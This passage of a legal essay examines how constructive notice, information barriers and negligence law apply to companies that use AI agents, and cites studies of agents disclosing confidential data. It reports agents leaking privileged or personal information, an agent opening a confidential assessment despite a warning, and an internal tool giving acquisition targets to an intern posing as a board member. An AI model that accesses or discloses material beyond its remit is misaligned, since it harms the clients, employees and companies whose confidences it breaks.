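Perrier avoids that result in an example about a bank that detects money laundering with an old system of fixed rules. Its competitors have adopted much more effective software. The bank has the data and staff to build something similar, but has not because of the cost. Perrier suggests that a regulator could argue the bank had constructive knowledge of a scheme that the better software would have detected. This goes further than deeming the bank to know what a search it never ran would have found, because here it never built the system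 that would have found the scheme. Diamantis's test of inferential distance would also compare the bank with its peers.

The Fifth Circuit's decision in *Merritt v. Texas Farm Bureau* (February 2026) shows how cautious courts can be about this step. Jerry Merritt managed insurance agents for a company that treated him as an independent contractor and did not record his hours. The trial judge ruled that he was an employee and had worked at least 816 hours of overtime, but the jury found that the company neither knew nor should have known about the overtime. Merritt argued on appeal that having no timekeeping system was itself a failure of reasonable diligence. The court rejected that argument because it would in effect have made the employer prove that it did not know.

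Merritt chose his own hours and earned more than $550,000 a year in commission, so the company had little reason to think about overtime. A bank with a legal duty to monitor transactions has much more reason to look for money laundering. But if the bank breaches that duty, a regulator can penalize the breach without treating the bank as having known about a particular scheme.

### What speed does not change

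The table sets the five considerations from the constructive notice cases beside the nearest measures of a retrieval system.

| What courts consider | Nearest measure of a retrieval system | Part of Perrier's score? |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a record existed | Whether the search covers the place that holds it | Only as a retrieval error |
| Whether a searcher could find it | Recall for the queries people would actually try | Yes |
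| How burdensome the search was | Time, cost and false alarms | Yes |
| Whether anything prompted the search | None | No |
| Who was responsible for the index | None | No |

Faster search mainly reduces the burden, but some remains because somebody has to deal with the results. With a recall of 0.90, the agent with 1,000 actions, 20 of them restricted, correctly flags 18. If it also wrongly flags 5% of the other 980, that adds 49 false alarms. A person who reviews all 67 flagged actions will find that nearly three in four were harmless, and may start approving them without reading them.

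A more basic problem is that nothing prompted the company to search. Each search may take five seconds, but a company could ask an unlimited number of questions about its own files. If it had notice of every answer, constructive notice would have no limit. The better view is that fast search should weaken the excuse that looking was too much trouble, but only where the company had a reason to look. That fits both the German duty to look things up and the American rule on inquiry notice.

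On this approach, the pump manufacturer would probably have had notice of the unread letter if it was often sued and its agent was about to permanently delete forty people's mail. The risk was obvious, and a standard search for legal threats would have taken seconds. The case for notice would be much weaker if the agent was only ordering steel.

If the agent did search, a log of its query and the results could settle much of the argument about hindsight. It would show what the system returned that day, so neither side would have to reconstruct what an ideal search might have found. But if the letter was ninth on the list and the agent went ahead anyway, the company could no longer argue that the threat was too hard to find.

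## How much should an agent be told, and what may be kept from it?

A company could try to solve these problems by giving its AI agents access to all its files. The pump manufacturer's agent would then have found the preservation order, but it would also have had the general counsel's opinion of the customer's case, the engineers' sick notes and any plans to sell the company. The law allows, and sometimes requires, a company to keep such information from most of its staff, and an agent that has it may pass it on.

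### Rules that reward ignorance

A large bank may advise companies on mergers in one department and trade shares in another. If the advisers learn that a client is about to receive a takeover bid, ordinary imputation would treat the whole bank as knowing it. Buying the client's shares could then expose the bank to a charge of insider trading. Banks therefore set up information barriers, which keep information in one part of an organization from reaching another.

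American law protects a bank whose information barrier works. Under the Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 10b5-1, anyone who trades while aware of inside information is generally treated as trading on it. But paragraph (c)(2) of the rule, in eCFR's *Trading “on the basis of” material nonpublic information in insider trading cases*, gives a firm a defense if the individual who made the investment decision was unaware of the information and the firm had reasonable policies to stop such individuals from breaking the law. Those policies may forbid trades in the affected shares or keep the people who decide from learning the information.

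Britain's Financial Conduct Authority has a similar rule in its Handbook, *SYSC 10.2 Chinese walls*. A firm does not act "with knowledge" if a barrier kept that knowledge from everyone who acted for it. The firm must take reasonable steps to keep the barrier effective and to monitor it. The protection applies only to some of the regulator's own rules, such as those on how firms treat their clients.

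Both rules refer to individuals, which causes difficulty if an AI agent chooses the trades. Suppose the agent has read a file from the merger department but the manager who supervises it has not. Under a literal reading of the American rule, the bank might be treated as if no individual who made the trading decision knew what the file said. The bank should still lose the defense, because it can hardly call its policies reasonable if its trading agent can open merger files.

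An agent can also breach a barrier without trading. In an example from *Generative AI on Wall Street* (2025), a bank's internal AI tool tells the sales and trading team that two companies will sign a merger the following Wednesday. The paper recommends a separate version of the tool for each division. A barrier between people relies on each employee's compliance, as *Artificial Organisations* (2026) points out. Separate versions of a tool could be more dependable, because a program cannot disclose the contents of a file it could not open.

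A law firm that hires a lawyer who used to work for the other side in a case can often keep the case if it promptly screens that lawyer from it, under Rule 1.10 of the American Bar Association's model rules, which many states follow in some form. An AI assistant that saved notes from the new lawyer's conversations and offered them to colleagues would defeat the screen. Courts do not impute to a firm what its agent must keep confidential for someone else, but that rule would do little to help once colleagues had actually learned the secret.

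Legal privilege is another reason to limit what agents receive. It lets a client refuse to disclose confidential communications with a lawyer about legal advice, but the client can lose it by sharing them with outsiders. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) warns that a drafting agent with email or court-filing tools can send privileged material to the wrong party. American courts often treat preservation orders as privileged. However, in *Major Tours v. Colorel* (2009), a federal court in New Jersey required a party to hand them over after signs that evidence had been lost. The pump manufacturer's IT agent needed five names and a ban on deletion, which it could have received without the lawyers' letter.

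Data protection law limits the reuse of personal information. *Data protection and privacy risks*, from the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, advises organizations not to give AI agents access to information "just because it might be useful in the future". Organizations need a specific purpose, and may process only the personal information that the purpose requires. But the same legal principle also requires the information to be adequate for that purpose. A company that tells an agent to delete personal mail without telling it which mail to keep can't easily justify the omission on data protection grounds.

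### What agents disclose when they have more

In *CI-Work*, Fu, Qin and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can use confidential material without spreading it. They gave nine models 125 simulated office tasks, such as gathering information from email and meeting notes and sending a summary to a colleague. Each task normally included four items the recipient needed and four the recipient should not see. Legal records, including privileged communications, were the largest group of sensitive items.

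| Model | Tasks with an improper disclosure | Needed items passed on |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 15.8% | 53.1% |
| GPT-5 | 27.8% | 93.0% |
| GPT-5, told to consider who should receive what | 22.1% | 84.9% |
| Grok-3 | 50.9% | 95.0% |

DeepSeek-R1 disclosed the least, partly because it passed on little information of any kind. Telling GPT-5 to think about each recipient reduced improper disclosures but made the summaries less complete. GPT-5's rate of improper disclosure nearly doubled when users listed places to look without first removing the sensitive ones.

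Fu and colleagues also varied the number of items from one of each kind to twelve. With more items, GPT-5 disclosed a smaller share of the sensitive ones but disclosed something improper in more tasks, because there were more sensitive items to disclose. This is a reason to limit what an agent receives even if it handles each item fairly well. Language models wrote most of the scenarios and judged the results, and stronger models have since come out, so the ranking matters less than these patterns.

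*HEAMS* (Goel, Lavoie and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern with a newer model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and personal rather than company information. With no memory of the user, the agent disclosed something inappropriate in 2.9% of 729 tasks, but judges rated only 33.9% of its answers helpful. With the user's whole history in its context window, 94.7% of its answers were helpful, but it disclosed something inappropriate in 69.0% of tasks. Only 29.1% of its answers were both helpful and free of such disclosures, slightly worse than with no memory.

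Goel and colleagues then added a filter to one memory system. A language model examined each retrieved item and passed on sensitive information only if the task clearly needed it. The share of tasks with an inappropriate disclosure fell from 57.6% to 31.8%, while the share of helpful answers fell only from 74.9% to 70.1%. This supports filtering information before the agent receives it rather than trusting the agent's discretion afterward, though 31.8% would still be far too high for a law firm.

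An organization that gives an agent too much information also cannot rely on a later instruction to forget it. Of five memory systems tested, the best complied with users' requests to forget a fact 47% of the time, and three never did, at least as the researchers had set them up.

Checking items one at a time can also miss secrets that the items reveal only in combination. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents 288 cases in which no single conversation reveals a secret but the whole history does. A list of departed engineers, a repair budget and a meeting with outside lawyers might each look harmless but together reveal that the pump manufacturer expects a lawsuit.

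The usual advice is to give an AI tool no more access than its user has. *Hasty Adoption of Internal AI Tools Can Expose Sensitive Data* (Norris, Rosenthal-Larrea and Nickles, 2026) describes a hypothetical intern who claims to be a board member and asks an internal tool for the company's acquisition targets. The tool finds them in old board minutes. Limiting the tool to the intern's own access would prevent this. But the same limit could have kept the preservation order from the pump manufacturer's agent, because an IT manager would not normally have access to the legal department's files.

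### Telling an agent only that an action is barred

An agent can obey a restriction without knowing the reason for it. In Wu and Gong's Titan example, the research department's program answers only yes or no.

Even that answer reveals something. Wu and Gong show that each reply gives away at most one bit, the information in a single yes or no, and that *k* replies give away at most *k* bits. If a share *p* of the possible questions would get the answer "barred", the average information in a reply is

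*H* = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*).

Suppose 5 of a company's 1,000 mailboxes are under a preservation order, so *p* is 0.005. A reply about a random mailbox then reveals only about 0.05 bits on average, because it is nearly always "allowed". But the one-bit limit applies only to the average, and a single reply of "barred" reveals log₂(1/0.005), or about 7.6 bits, because it narrows 1,000 mailboxes to 5.

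Bits also don't measure how much a fact matters. A trader who learns that the bank has barred trades in one company's shares may guess that a takeover is coming. Someone who asks about all 1,000 mailboxes will learn the names of the five engineers. If the engineers all worked on the same pump, the reason for the order will be easy to guess.

A company can make the answer "barred" less revealing by using it for several kinds of restriction. If it also covers tax audits and pay disputes, and 40 mailboxes are restricted in total, a barred mailbox has only a one-in-eight chance of being connected with the pumps. The company can also let agents ask only about actions they are about to take, and investigate anyone who asks unusually often.

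Wu and Gong describe another option, in which the program reports only how many items in a batch are restricted. For forty mailboxes, this count reveals at most log₂ 41 bits (about 5.4) instead of 40. The IT agent would learn that two mailboxes were restricted but not which ones, so it would have to leave all forty alone or refer the job to the legal department.

A bare refusal can also cause practical problems. An agent told only that it may not delete a mailbox might instead strip out the attachments to save space, which would destroy evidence too. The reply should describe everything the agent must avoid, for example "do not delete, move or alter this mailbox until the legal department releases it", and name someone who can handle objections.

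People may want more than a plain no. Wu and Gong asked 24 security, software and compliance staff to review their system's decisions, and the staff rated its explanations 4.3 out of 5 for clarity. But those explanations named the item, the department and the restriction, so the result doesn't show that people would accept a refusal without those details.

### When a barrier becomes a way to stay ignorant

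A company that wanted to avoid awkward facts could also call its arrangements an information barrier. Nyquist and colleagues note that courts are reluctant to let companies escape liability by deliberately dividing up knowledge, as Judge Tatel was in the SAIC case. They add that prosecutors might treat a company's policies as evidence of a guilty state of mind.

The most useful way to tell a legitimate information barrier from wilful blindness is to ask whom the secrecy protects. A bank's barrier protects its merger clients and the investors who trade with it, and a law firm's screen protects a former client. If the secrecy benefits only the company, because its agents can go on making statements or deleting records when an informed person would have stopped them, it looks much more like wilful blindness.

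It also matters whether anyone who knows the secret can prevent the prohibited act. A bank's compliance department can see information on both sides of the barrier and stop a trade. The pump manufacturer had good reason to keep IT out of its case-management system, but it gave the legal department no way to stop a deletion. That omission was careless, but nothing in the facts so far suggests that the company planned to stay ignorant.

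The case would be different if the IT department had asked for its agent to be cut off from preservation orders because they kept interrupting its work. The agent would have received the same information and deleted the same forty mailboxes, but somebody would have foreseen that it might destroy evidence and arranged for it not to learn of the orders. A company can more easily defend a barrier that it sets up in advance, explains in writing and tests regularly than one it puts up shortly after bad news.

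### How much care is enough?

Keeping an agent informed costs money and creates risks of its own, so a company can't supply every fact that might conceivably matter. American negligence law has a well-known formula for deciding when a precaution is worth its cost. It comes from Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*. In January 1944 the barge *Anna C* broke loose in New York harbor and sank with its cargo of flour while its attendant was ashore. Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether its owner should have kept someone aboard. He reasoned that an owner is negligent if the burden of a precaution, *B*, is less than the probability of harm, *P*, multiplied by the size of the loss, *L*:

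*B* < *P* × *L*.

To apply this to the preservation order, suppose the pump manufacturer clears out old mailboxes twelve times a year. The numbers here are invented. Each clear-out has a 2% chance of including a mailbox under an order, and losing one causes $300,000 of harm on average, including harm to the other side's case. Without precautions, the expected loss is 12 × 0.02 × $300,000, or $72,000 a year.

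The company could send the list of names to the legal department before each clear-out. This costs $200 of staff time and catches 90% of the mistakes, which leaves an expected loss of $7,200. The company could then add a second precaution that catches 90% of the remaining mistakes. The table compares the cost of each step with the loss it prevents.

| Precaution | Cost per year | Expected loss prevented per year | Worth its cost? |
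|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the legal department before each clear-out | $2,400 | $64,800 | Yes |
| Also connect the mail system to a list of protected names | $9,000 | $6,480 | No |
| Also give the agent the legal department's files | $21,000 | $6,480 | No |

Giving the agent access to the legal files would cost only $1,000 in staff time. The other $20,000 is the expected annual loss from disclosure, assuming a 1% chance each year that the agent reveals the lawyers' view of the case and causes $2 million of harm. The burden of informing an agent includes the risk that it will disclose what it learns, so giving it a list of names can be a better precaution than giving it the files the list came from.

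Asking the legal department is worthwhile under almost any plausible numbers. With the other figures unchanged, it pays for itself as long as at least one clear-out in 1,350 includes a protected mailbox. Whether connecting the systems is worthwhile depends much more on the figures. If the company ran 24 clear-outs a year instead of twelve, the connection would prevent $12,960 of losses at the same cost of $9,000. Companies that use agents heavily therefore have more reason to automate their checks.

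Courts rarely calculate this way, and they do not apply Hand's formula to every legal duty. Under Rule 37(e), a judge asks whether the company took reasonable steps to preserve the mail, and can consider cost but need not do a calculation. In Germany, a company can be deemed to know something even if it took reasonable care in training its staff. The formula is most useful for showing what makes a missing fact worth supplying.

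### Which facts should come first?

The strongest candidates have four features, each of which affects the formula:

- **The fact decides whether the action is allowed.** Supplying it can then prevent the harm. The names of the five engineers would have changed what the IT agent should do, but the customer's reasons for suing would not.
- **The organization already has it.** The company only has to deliver the fact, which usually costs much less than discovering it.
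- **The task does not suggest it.** Agents seldom ask about such a fact, so the probability of harm stays high unless someone supplies it.
- **The action is hard to undo.** If the mail system kept deleted mailboxes for 90 days, the legal department would have a chance to correct the mistake. Permanent deletion makes the loss larger.

The preservation order has all four, and so does the service calendar in the earlier example of the agent that restarted a pump while a contractor was repairing it. A freeze on steel purchases has the first three, but the company can often cancel an order for a fee, so it matters less if the purchasing agent is told a day late.

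A company must sometimes keep a fact secret even when the fact has all four features. Suppose the pump manufacturer is negotiating to buy a competitor and uses an AI agent to invest its spare cash. The agent must not buy the competitor's shares, but telling it about the talks would put the secret in one more place. The company could instead make the trading software reject orders for any shares on a list that includes the competitor's.

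### What a log can prove

After something goes wrong, both sides will want to know what the agent had been told. Many systems log only what the agent did, when, and whether the software permitted it. Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, argues that such logs are often not enough. In Janssen's example, one agent reads confidential papers about a deal and another sends messages to a trading desk. Both actions are permitted, but a log of them can't show whether anything from the papers reached the traders.

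To answer that, the log would have to label the papers as confidential and the trading desk as outside the barrier, and trace where the content of the message came from. Even then, it could miss a leak if a summary had lost its source, or if an employee had read something on one screen and typed it into another. A detailed log can also be false or incomplete. Janssen has designed an experiment in which experts would try to decide such cases from different kinds of log, but had not reported results by July 2026.

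A log of the whole context window is stronger evidence, because it preserves the text the model received at each step. The pump manufacturer's log would contain no mention of the preservation order, which would help the company answer a charge that it used the agent to destroy evidence on purpose. A bank could use such a log to show that its trading agent had received nothing from the merger department.

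But the pump manufacturer's log would also help the customer. It would prove that the company had let an agent permanently delete mail without giving it access to preservation orders, which is good evidence that the company did not take reasonable steps. If logs from earlier clear-outs showed the same lack of access, the company could hardly claim that this was an isolated mistake.

If the order did appear in the context window, the company could no longer blame a failure to deliver it. The log would also damage the company's case, because the customer could argue that the company had given its agent the order and still let the deletion go ahead. But the log would not prove that the order had influenced the model, just as proof that Intel had sent a disclosure did not prove that Sulyma was aware of its contents.

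Logs can also contain information that the agent's final answer leaves out. In a test case from *PrivacyPeek* (2026), an agent had to review the compliance status of a clinical trial. Despite a warning, it also opened a confidential assessment and learned that a participant had wanted to withdraw but had been persuaded to stay. Its answer did not mention this, but a follow-up question showed that it had the information. In a real trial, a log of the agent opening that assessment could become evidence that the company's system had processed the participant's wish to leave.

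A full log contains a copy of everything the agent read, so it needs the same protection as the original documents. Once a company expects a lawsuit, it may have to preserve relevant logs as well as email. If the pump manufacturer's software erased its logs after 30 days, the record of what the agent received in June would be gone by August.
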